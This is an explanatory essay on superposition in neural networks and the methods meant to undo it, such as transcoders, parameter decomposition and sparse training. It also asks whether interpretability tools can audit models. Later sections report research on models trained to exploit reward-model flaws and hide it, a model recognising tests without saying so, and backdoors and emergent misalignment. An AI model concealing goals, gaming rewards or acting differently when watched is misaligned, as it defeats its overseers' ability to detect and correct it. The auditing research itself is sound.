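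When the attention patterns and scaling factors are held fixed, the connections between features are linear, so their contributions can be added up. If a feature receives a total input of 10, for example, 6 might come from other features in the graph, 1 from a token and 3 from error terms. Researchers can check the graph by changing a feature in the model and observing the effect on the output.

Restricting the analysis to one prompt removes most of the interference weights, because an inactive feature contributes nothing. Ten million features have about 100 trillion possible connections, but a prompt that activates 5,000 features can use at most 25 million of them. Interference between active features remains, as it should, because it affects the output on that prompt.

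In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They found, as Willison recounts in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. A list of features could not have shown this, because the finding depends on how the features connect.

The error terms limit how much a graph explains. Adding them back makes the reconstruction exact, so a match with the original output is not evidence that the transcoder captured the computation. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method, calculates what each error term influences but not what influences it. In the example above, 30% of the feature's input would be unexplained because it couldn't be traced back any further.

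Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing* reports that, without the error terms, the largest transcoder's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. This is a demanding test, because the transcoder replaces every MLP layer at once. But the 50% doesn't measure how many prompts people can explain, because a replacement model can choose the same token through different steps, and a graph with the right steps can still be too large or vague to understand.

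The method also leaves out much of what attention does. *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the research, notes that the method freezes the attention patterns. The graph can therefore show that information about a name moved from an earlier sentence to the current token, but not why the model attended to that name instead of another, even when that choice is the important part of the computation.

A collection of such graphs doesn't necessarily describe the whole model, because a connection missing from a thousand graphs might matter on the next prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe the model more generally by weighting connections according to how often their features are active together, and Turner and colleagues' ranking develops this idea. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. This suggests that these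 weights are interference, but features that are active together only very rarely could produce the same result.

Some later work tries to prevent the problem during transcoder training. Turner and colleagues describe cross-layer transcoders that learn to keep only a few connections for each feature. Others have traced circuits directly between neurons, which avoids the transcoder's errors but does not remove overlaps in the residual stream.

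### Splitting the weights

A transcoder has a different structure from the layer it imitates, so it can reproduce the layer's outputs without revealing which weights produced them. Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and other researchers proposed parameter decomposition, which divides the network's weights, instead of its activations, into separate mechanisms.

Their first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, came out in 2025. It represents all the weights of a network as a sum of components, and training favors components that meet three conditions:

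- they add up to the original weights;
- only a few of them matter on any given input;
- each one is as simple as possible.

The method found the known mechanisms in toy models. But each component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components would take a thousand times as much memory.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later in 2025, makes the pieces much smaller. It splits each weight matrix into parts that read from one direction and write along another:

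*W* ≈ Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

For a square matrix with 1,000 rows, each part takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The method can use more parts than the matrix has rows, so it can represent mechanisms that share neurons. A second network estimates each part's importance for a given token, from 0 to 1. The method then weakens the unimportant parts by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

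The latest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. This matters because two parts can cancel each other. If one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. A test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant parts together would miss both.

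Braun and colleagues applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that it needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, that its parts were about as easy for people to interpret, and that it produced less feature splitting. The method also works on attention, where it found computations spread over several attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. In one demonstration, they edited the weights to change how the model predicts emoticons.

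These results address two weaknesses of circuit tracing, which treats attention incompletely and analyzes a substitute for the real computation. But the method's developers at Goodfire made the comparison themselves, and the model is nearly 500 times smaller than Qwen3-32B. The smaller parts removed the worst memory problem, but the search for damaging combinations requires extra runs of the model throughout training. Nobody can test every combination, because even 300 unimportant parts can be kept or removed in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

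Parameter decomposition doesn't remove interference between layers either. Turner and colleagues note that connections between the parts still pass through the residual stream, where unrelated directions overlap. Even if every part were a real mechanism, researchers would still have to distinguish meaningful interactions between parts from interference.

Olah and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a network's weights may not be a sum of separate mechanisms. Suppose a network stores two features in opposite directions along a single dimension and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Splitting it into 1 + 1 would give each feature only half the weight it needs, while treating it as a single part would combine two computations that a larger network would keep separate. When features share weights only partly, there may be no natural way to divide them. If this is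 common in language models, faster training won't be enough, because the method assumes that the weights can be divided this way.

The compressed-computation network was meant to test these methods, but Bhagat and colleagues' result made it unclear what a correct decomposition of it should look like. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their new version instead. They know most of its mechanism, so they can check whether a decomposition finds the combination of neurons that computes each function.

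## Can networks be trained so that superposition does not arise?

Researchers can train small language models with much less superposition than usual, but nobody has done this for a large model or shown that the resulting loss of performance or increase in size becomes acceptable. Training such models was one of the three strategies that came out of the 2022 toy-model work, and it directly tests the claim that superposition is now an engineering problem. If superposition lets a network do more with the same neurons, removing it should make the network worse or larger, by an amount that researchers can measure. If that amount shrank as models grew, researchers could build readable models and would not need to untangle unreadable ones.

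Shi and colleagues define the benefit of superposition by comparing a representation's error with that of the best perpendicular arrangement of the same width. Suppose the toy model has one dimension for two equally important features, each active 1% of the time. By the earlier formulas, storing them in opposite directions gives an average error of about 0.00003, while keeping only one gives 0.0033, about a hundred times more. A second dimension removes the error altogether. Avoiding superposition therefore means accepting a less accurate network or making it wider, which takes more computing power.

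Researchers can't do this calculation for a language model because its features are unknown, so they train a second model under some constraint and compare the two.

### Early attempts

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons in each MLP layer compete. They replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest values get most of the total. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each neuron's value is multiplied by its share. A feature that lies on one neuron, as (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps about 95% of its length. A feature of the same length spread over all four, as (2, 2, 2, 2), shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its length.

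In a blinded comparison, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60% with SoLU, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. The SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, removed this loss, but the rescaling also restores features that SoLU has shrunk. Features spread over many neurons could therefore remain as small activations, which someone looking at the neurons would probably ignore.

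Elhage and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for superposition. The penalty disappeared once the network had a way to bring superposition back, as the hypothesis predicts. However, they had added the LayerNorm expecting it to improve training, and it may have done so as well as restoring superposition, so we can't tell from the size of the recovery how much superposition improves performance.

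A toy experiment later that year suggested that networks might sometimes have readable neurons without hurting performance. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 rare features into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection, then trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but some had mostly polysemantic neurons, while in one network 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one neuron to themselves. Training reliably produced readable neurons when all the neurons started with a strongly negative bias. As in the earlier toy model, a negative bias filters out small amounts of interference.

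These networks had twice as many neurons as features. When there were somewhat fewer neurons than features, the readable solutions had a slightly higher loss. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for extra neurons by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers did better with the same computing power. Their method made the neurons readable, but the 512 features still overlapped in the 64-number input, which is the equivalent of the residual stream.

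Later work hasn't settled whether dedicated neurons help or harm performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, cites one study on each side. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 also became readable without getting larger, apparently with no loss of performance.

### Removing the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted the weights instead of the activations. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. Reading a feature takes 100 weights if it is spread over 100 coordinates of the residual stream (which they call channels), but only one if it has its own channel. Limiting the number of nonzero weights therefore favors giving features their own channels.

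After each training step, the method keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually from 100% to the target, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Weights set to zero still receive updates, so a connection can return if it becomes useful. The method also allows only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at the points where layers read and write.

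Weight sparsity deals with interference weights as well as polysemantic neurons. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes it as a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights, because connections that serve no purpose mostly don't exist.

To see whether the models were easier to understand, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it:

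1. Give every node an on–off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel.
2. Hold each switched-off node at its average activation over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches to reduce the error on the task plus a charge for every node that stays on. Training uses an approximate slope for the switches, as it does for JumpReLU autoencoders.
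4. Take the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

When sparse and dense models had equal loss on ordinary text, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

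### How one model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the team could explain all of it. When the string opens, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects the start of the string. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

At the end of the string, a later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening quotation mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which encodes the mark's type. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

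The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of these components also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the model is still partly polysemantic. Gao and colleagues found more polysemanticity in circuits for harder tasks, where concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

A second circuit detects nested lists by averaging an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose the signal is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. One bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold between these values separates flat lists from nested ones. But two brackets in forty tokens give only 0.05. This led to the prediction that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and when tested, it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

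This is the best evidence in the paper that studying a readable model can teach us something about an ordinary one. A person worked out a mechanism, used it to predict a failure nobody had looked for, and found that failure in models trained without the constraint. However, the circuit was much less isolated than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thought it would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

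### What the sparse models cost

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this is due to hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 does roughly 16 times as much arithmetic per second that way as it does otherwise. The training method also calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights to update.

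The figure is a poor measure of how much capability superposition provides, because better software could reduce it without changing what the model represents. A model with no superposition might need more compute, since these models still have some.

When Gao and colleagues made a weight-sparse model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its loss fell and its circuits got smaller. But this compares sparse models only with one another, so it doesn't show that the gap to dense models narrows. The team also couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes that range as difficult. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they rule out training a frontier model this way.

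### Are the small circuits faithful?

A small circuit is useful only if it reflects how the model works. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the pruning sometimes produced circuits that misrepresented the model.

In one test, Drori made up a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the sensible version, where the correct word is "she" or "he", had about 10 nodes. The model would not have learned a circuit for the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled one from parts that do other things.

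Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Every training example had one boy and one girl, so a circuit could predict the pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have matched the first name. But many of the pruning runs produced circuits that relied on the second name instead.

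Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He also switched nodes off completely instead of holding them at their average, which gave smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse. One commenter suggested searching for the most damaging combination of removals, as is done in parameter decomposition. OpenAI's circuits also fall short on stricter tests. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to get good results when they replaced irrelevant nodes with values from other texts instead of their averages.

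Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual MLP weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else repaired no more than 25%.

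| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes individual weights easier to describe, and the advantage is larger under the stricter test. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable short rule, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

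### Letting only a few neurons fire

Limiting how many neurons fire is much more efficient than restricting the weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, and let only the strongest eight fire on each token. Descriptions of its neurons predicted when they fired with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50%. A dense model with as many neurons reached only 67%, so most of the gain came from limiting how many fire. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability that the full model assigned to its answer, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

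The sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as the dense model with the same loss. Choosing the strongest eight requires calculating the input to all 8,192, so even software that skipped the inactive neurons afterwards would do about four times as much arithmetic in these layers as the dense model does.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 such models and fitted the loss as

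*L* = 1.696 *M*^(−0.038) *K*^(−0.015)

Here *M* is the number of neurons per residual dimension and *K* is the number allowed to fire. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. The paper presents this as a route to larger interpretable models, since mixture-of-experts designs already widen layers 8 to 64 times without a matching rise in computation. But those designs choose among large blocks of neurons, whereas this one has to compare every neuron in the layer. In the widest, sparsest model, 23% of the neurons had stopped firing. All 35 models had five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so the formula can't show whether the penalty for sparsity shrinks in larger models.

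This design also moves superposition into the residual stream instead of removing it. The five layers write along 40,960 directions into the stream's 256 dimensions, or 160 directions per dimension, compared with 20 in the dense model with the same loss. The neurons are easier to interpret, but interference between layers remains.

When the researchers trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons. This supports the original idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for several features. It doesn't settle the dispute with Cammarata, because the dense layer had to copy existing features and couldn't learn broader ones instead, as his smaller versions of InceptionV1 did.

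### From small models to frontier models

The largest of these interpretable models have tens of millions of nonzero weights, about a thousandth as many as Qwen3-32B. OpenAI's team hopes to match the ability of GPT-3, a 2020 model, and to find patterns there that also occur in frontier models. The second hope has some support, since the same tokens tend to be hard for sparse and dense models, and the bracket mistake appeared in both. But a shared mistake on a simple task doesn't show that two models plan or deceive in the same way. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the forum post that announced the paper, asked how the method would handle a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

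Small models are more immediately useful for testing other methods. In the children's-story model, researchers know which directions each MLP layer writes. Even with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, a sparse autoencoder's closest latents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the true directions. A transcoder reached 0.71. If a method can't recover known units under such good conditions, the units it finds in a frontier model deserve little trust, though a method that does recover them could still fail on a frontier model.

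Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They linked the two with "bridges", which translate activations between the models, in both directions, before each layer. They trained this system so that a run that started in one model and finished in the other would give nearly the same predictions as the dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, to a signal for whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

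The bridges bring back reconstruction error, because each one is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's channels. The dense model in these tests had only four layers, and the team considers it infeasible to explain a whole frontier model this way. They suggest training a bridged model on a narrow range of text, such as text involving deception or refusal. That would take less compute, but someone would first have to collect examples of the behavior, and the resulting model could miss forms of deception that the examples don't include.

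## What would still stand in the way if superposition were undone?

With a perfect list of features, researchers would still have to work out what the features do together, how they behave on inputs nobody has tried, and whether the descriptions of them are true. The list would also have to be useful, and in most direct comparisons so far, imperfect ways of undoing superposition have not produced better tools than methods that ignore it. They should have if superposition were the main thing preventing people from understanding and controlling models.

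### Looking for a known concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench* to compare methods for detecting a concept in a language model's activations and for steering the model toward it. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, which should have favored sparse autoencoders. A language model then wrote texts with and without each concept.

The detection score was the chance that a method would rank a text containing the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. In the steering test, each method pushed the model toward the concept while the model answered an unrelated request. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The final score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

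Sparse autoencoders scored about 0.70 for detecting a concept and 0.17 for steering the model toward it. A much simpler method subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the difference as a direction. It scored 0.94 for detection and 0.24 for steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 for steering.

Part of the problem was choosing the wrong latent. When Wu and colleagues chose latents using labeled examples instead of the published labels, the detection score rose to about 0.92, but steering didn't improve. A latent that fires on a concept is often not the one that makes the model write about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) chose latents by their effect on the model's output, which made steering two to three times as effective and brought it close to supervised methods.

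In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which dictionaries might help a classifier. They tested classifiers on 113 datasets, including versions with few examples, wrong labels, one very rare category, or test data unlike the training data. With so many datasets, any method will win on some by luck, so they compared sets of methods instead of individual ones. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best method from a set of ordinary classifiers, then chose again from the same set plus classifiers built on latents. Adding the latent-based classifiers did not consistently improve results on the test data. Latents also seemed good at exposing mislabeled data and misleading correlations, but simple methods gave similar results.

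Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) unlike the training examples. A linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. Small combinations of latents worked on familiar requests but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it still considered them useful for exploring a model.

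Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* also reports that in 2024 and 2025, practical uses of features generally failed to beat simpler methods. Better dictionaries might reverse some of these results. But a probe has a lasting advantage because it can succeed without anyone undoing superposition. It needs only one direction, and training can tilt that direction away from the features that would interfere with it most often. Listing all of a model's features requires finding every direction without labels. Superposition is therefore a much smaller obstacle to detecting harmful requests than to listing everything a model represents.

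### Looking for an unknown problem

Each of these tests began with a concept that researchers could name and collect examples of. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that a sparse autoencoder is the wrong tool for such concepts. Its advantage is that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Safety researchers often need this, because they don't know what a badly trained model has learned.

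Anthropic created such a case for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a model a secret goal. The model read invented documents describing 52 flaws in the scoring systems that companies use to train AI assistants, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then learned to exploit many of these flaws and to hide this. Four teams that knew nothing about this training had to find out what was wrong with the model.

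Three teams succeeded, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of them used interpretability tools productively. One approach was to find latents that were active during suspicious answers, then read the training texts that activated those latents most strongly. This led auditors to the documents about scoring flaws.

The comparison doesn't show how much the dictionaries helped. All three successful teams could inspect the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. An auditor who searched the data for odd documents might have succeeded without a dictionary. The experiment also tested only one model with one planted goal. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, which researchers can use to measure how often a tool helps.

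### Neurons as tools

If dictionaries are useful mainly for exploration, neurons might serve the same purpose without the need to train a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open models in the second part of their study. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for each task using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, an automated description of it, and a readout of what it contributed to the output.

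The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, as latents had in the earlier tests. But for steering, adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream worked about as well as trained methods.

The neurons may be more useful for finding out what further training has changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. Their test models had three kinds of problem:

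- **Backdoors**, where a particular trigger sets off bad behavior.
- **Emergent misalignment**, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Subliminal learning**, where a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text never mentions it.

In one study, retraining reused functions the neurons already had, and comparing the original and retrained models helped an auditor find the hidden behavior. Because of this reuse, a description of a neuron written for the original model should still apply after retraining. Each neuron also corresponds to the same neuron in the retrained model, so auditors don't have to match them up first, as they would with the latents of two separately trained dictionaries. But the method requires the original model, which outside auditors may not have.

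Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and they usually check the result by asking questions and seeing whether accuracy has fallen. Shone and Dunlap tested these methods on knowledge about cyberattacks and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The methods that worked on more than the training examples seemed to act like backdoors in reverse, with the topic itself triggering bad answers. Such a model would pass the accuracy test, but someone who disabled the trigger might recover the facts.

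These results weaken the case that superposition is the barrier to practical tools, since the researchers got useful steering and auditing from neurons without separating any features. But the results don't show that neurons are enough for an audit, because the auditors were looking for problems that experimenters had planted and could compare the model with an unmodified one.

### Translating activations into words

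Another approach leaves the features mixed and asks a language model to describe the mixture. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to do this:

1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector *h* from the original model and writes a short text about it.
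2. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only that text and produces a vector *ĥ*.
3. Training reduces the error |*h* − *ĥ*|². The verbalizer learns to write texts from which the reconstructor can recover the vector, and the reconstructor learns to read them.

A sparse autoencoder gives only a list of active latents, but a natural language autoencoder can write a sentence about how several things relate, such as that the user seems to be a doctor testing the model's knowledge. The verbalizer, which writes this text, chooses discrete words, so training can't pass gradients back through them. The team therefore used reinforcement learning, which tries different texts and makes the ones that lead to low error more likely.

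Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, and found that the explanations became more informative as training went on. In a pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the explanations showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so in its answers. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

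The team also gave the method to AI agents that had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the model's training data, agents found the motive in 12% of trials when they had the method's explanations and in less than 3% when they didn't. This is a large relative improvement, but agents with the explanations still failed in about 88% of trials.

Repeating the audit would help only if someone could recognize the right answer. If 20 attempts were independent, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one would find the motive, compared with at most 46% without the explanations. But 17 or 18 of the attempts would typically produce a wrong answer or none, and in a real audit nobody would know which answer to believe. The attempts also wouldn't be fully independent, since a misleading explanation could fool every agent in the same way.

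The greater weakness is that training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true explanations. Suppose the verbalizer described every activation on French text as "a harbor at dawn" and the reconstructor learned that this phrase meant French text. The explanation would be false even though the reconstruction error was low. Starting both copies from a model that already uses words with their normal meanings makes such a code less likely, but low reconstruction error doesn't rule it out. An explanation can also contain false details that the reconstructor ignores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not directly encourage faithfulness, and they checked their case studies with other methods.

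Other methods go further by asking a model questions. Anthropic has trained "activation oracles", language models that answer questions about activations, and tested whether they could uncover misalignment introduced by further training. It has also trained "introspection adapters", which make a model report behaviors it learned during such training. None of these methods requires a list of features, but they can't replace one, because a dangerous feature may be present even if the model doesn't mention it.

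### Harmless parts in harmful combinations

Even a complete list of perfectly separated features would not establish that a model is safe, because the danger might lie in how they combine. In an example from Neel Nanda, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Each neuron could have a single, accurate description, and neither description would include the plan.

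Nobody could inspect all the combinations. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, which form about 1.3 trillion pairs, and a combination could involve thousands of neurons. But most combinations don't matter, because they affect the output only if something later in the model responds to them. If a later neuron fires on pointed objects together with socks and starts the plan, that neuron is also on the list, and a good description of it should reveal the plan. The harder case is a combination that acts through many small contributions, so that no single later neuron represents it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

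How much of a model people understand also depends on what counts as understanding a part. Jacob Hilton's estimate that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings seems to conflict with Cammarata's finding that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. In Qwen3-32B, 0.01% of the MLP neurons would be only about 160, and automated methods have described far more than that. Hilton's figure is therefore plausible only under a stricter standard, where understanding a neuron means being able to explain how it contributes to the model's decisions. His number is a judgement rather than a measurement, but knowing what makes a neuron fire does fall short of that standard, and would still do so if superposition were undone.

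### Too many parts to read

The number of features is also a problem in its own right. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's features. His count seems to include the dead latents in the team's largest dictionary. Without those, the share is closer to 1%.

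Describing a billion features may be an engineering problem. If an AI system could write each description for a cent, all of them would cost $10 million, which a large AI company could afford. Using the descriptions is harder. A short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them uninformative, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). If 300 features are active on each token, a 1,000-token transcript has 300,000 activations at one layer. Studying neurons instead of features doesn't avoid this problem, since inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on every token.

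One response in the same Anthropic update is to train "turn-averaged" dictionaries, which describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of one token at a time. This makes the output much shorter, but averaging hides brief events. A feature that fires at strength 10 on only one token in a 500-token turn has an average strength of 0.02. If the aim is to catch a model in a brief deception, averaging may remove the most important evidence.

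### Explanations that hold only for familiar text

Researchers describe a feature or neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it, so the description depends on which inputs they use. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT suggested one meaning in one dataset and a different meaning in another. Shone and Dunlap cite this among the observations that made people give up on neurons. Superposition could cause the difference, but the neuron could also have one broad meaning, with each dataset covering part of it.

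testingthewaters argues that the choice of text is the most important part of any claim that neurons are readable, because the original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. They suggest checking explanations on several unusual kinds of text, including:

- patterns invented for the test, which a model can only learn from the prompt itself;
- random words and rare tokens that make models behave strangely;
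- system prompts and other documents that companies emphasize during training;
- jailbreaks and malicious requests.

They also propose a simple standard, that an explanation should help you predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt would. You learn nothing new when a poetry neuron fires on a request for a poem, but you might learn something when a fraud neuron fires on a request for help with an invoice.

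Many of the published tests don't meet this standard because they use ordinary text. Nobody knows, for example, how well the judge model in Tigges and colleagues' detection test would do on jailbreaks. Testing more kinds of text would help and requires no new ideas. But a model's most dangerous behavior might appear only in situations testers can't create, such as when it controls real systems and has good reason to think nobody is watching.

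### Checking that an explanation is right

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, divide reverse-engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Undoing superposition would complete only the first step. Researchers also have not agreed on a test that a description of a part must pass.

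An experiment published in 2026 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, illustrates the difficulty. Researchers collected ten groups of three to five features whose standard descriptions looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when they multiplied its activation by a negative number. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features appeared to be about blue, judging by the output words they promoted. On closer inspection, neither the texts that activated one of them nor its later effects were specific to blue.

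The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have the effect, and varied how much information they gave it about each one. Random guessing would find the right feature 20% to 33% of the time, and ten groups are too few for precise conclusions. Still, the examples show why a description can be accurate about when a feature fires but predict its effect poorly. *AxBench* found the same problem in correctly labeled latents that steered the model badly.

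Direct interventions are the best available check because they show whether changing a part of the model changes its behavior as predicted. But researchers have to choose the prompts, the size of the change and the outcome to measure, and a feature that has no effect on one prompt may matter on another. With a billion features, they could test only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. Automated scores take much less work, but some of them were nearly the same for trained networks as for random ones.

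### How researchers rank the obstacles

Researchers disagree about which of these problems matters most, partly because they want different things from interpretability. Sawant and Krejčí give superposition the most weight. They write in their survey that the limits of earlier methods, such as probes and attention maps, "exposed a deeper obstacle: superposition". They argue that any analysis of raw activations can mislead if each neuron mixes several concepts.

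This is weak evidence for the ranking, because the survey is designed to map the field, not to assess the quality of the studies it covers. It also assumes that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, which the recent neuron studies dispute. Sawant and Krejčí name another condition that sounds even more fundamental. They write that efforts to understand language models are "practically doomed to failure" unless similar networks form similar circuits. That probably goes too far, because automated tools that need little effort to run could analyze each new model from scratch. But if similar networks don't form similar circuits, an explanation of one model might be useless for the next, even without superposition.

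"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a 2025 paper by researchers from many organizations, treats finding the right way to divide a network into parts as one problem among many. The others include describing the parts, validating the descriptions, automating the work and making the results useful for monitoring, and the paper doesn't rank them in a single order. It also cautions that probes, a simpler alternative, need carefully chosen data and detect correlations, so a probe for deception might respond to something that merely tends to accompany deception.

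Amodei treats superposition as an obstacle that has largely passed. He writes that it "blocked progress for a while" until sparse autoencoders offered a way to find clearer concepts. He now emphasizes the number of features still to find, the manual work of tracing circuits and the lack of practical uses. On the last problem, he asks what use it would be for researchers to know every concept and circuit in a model.

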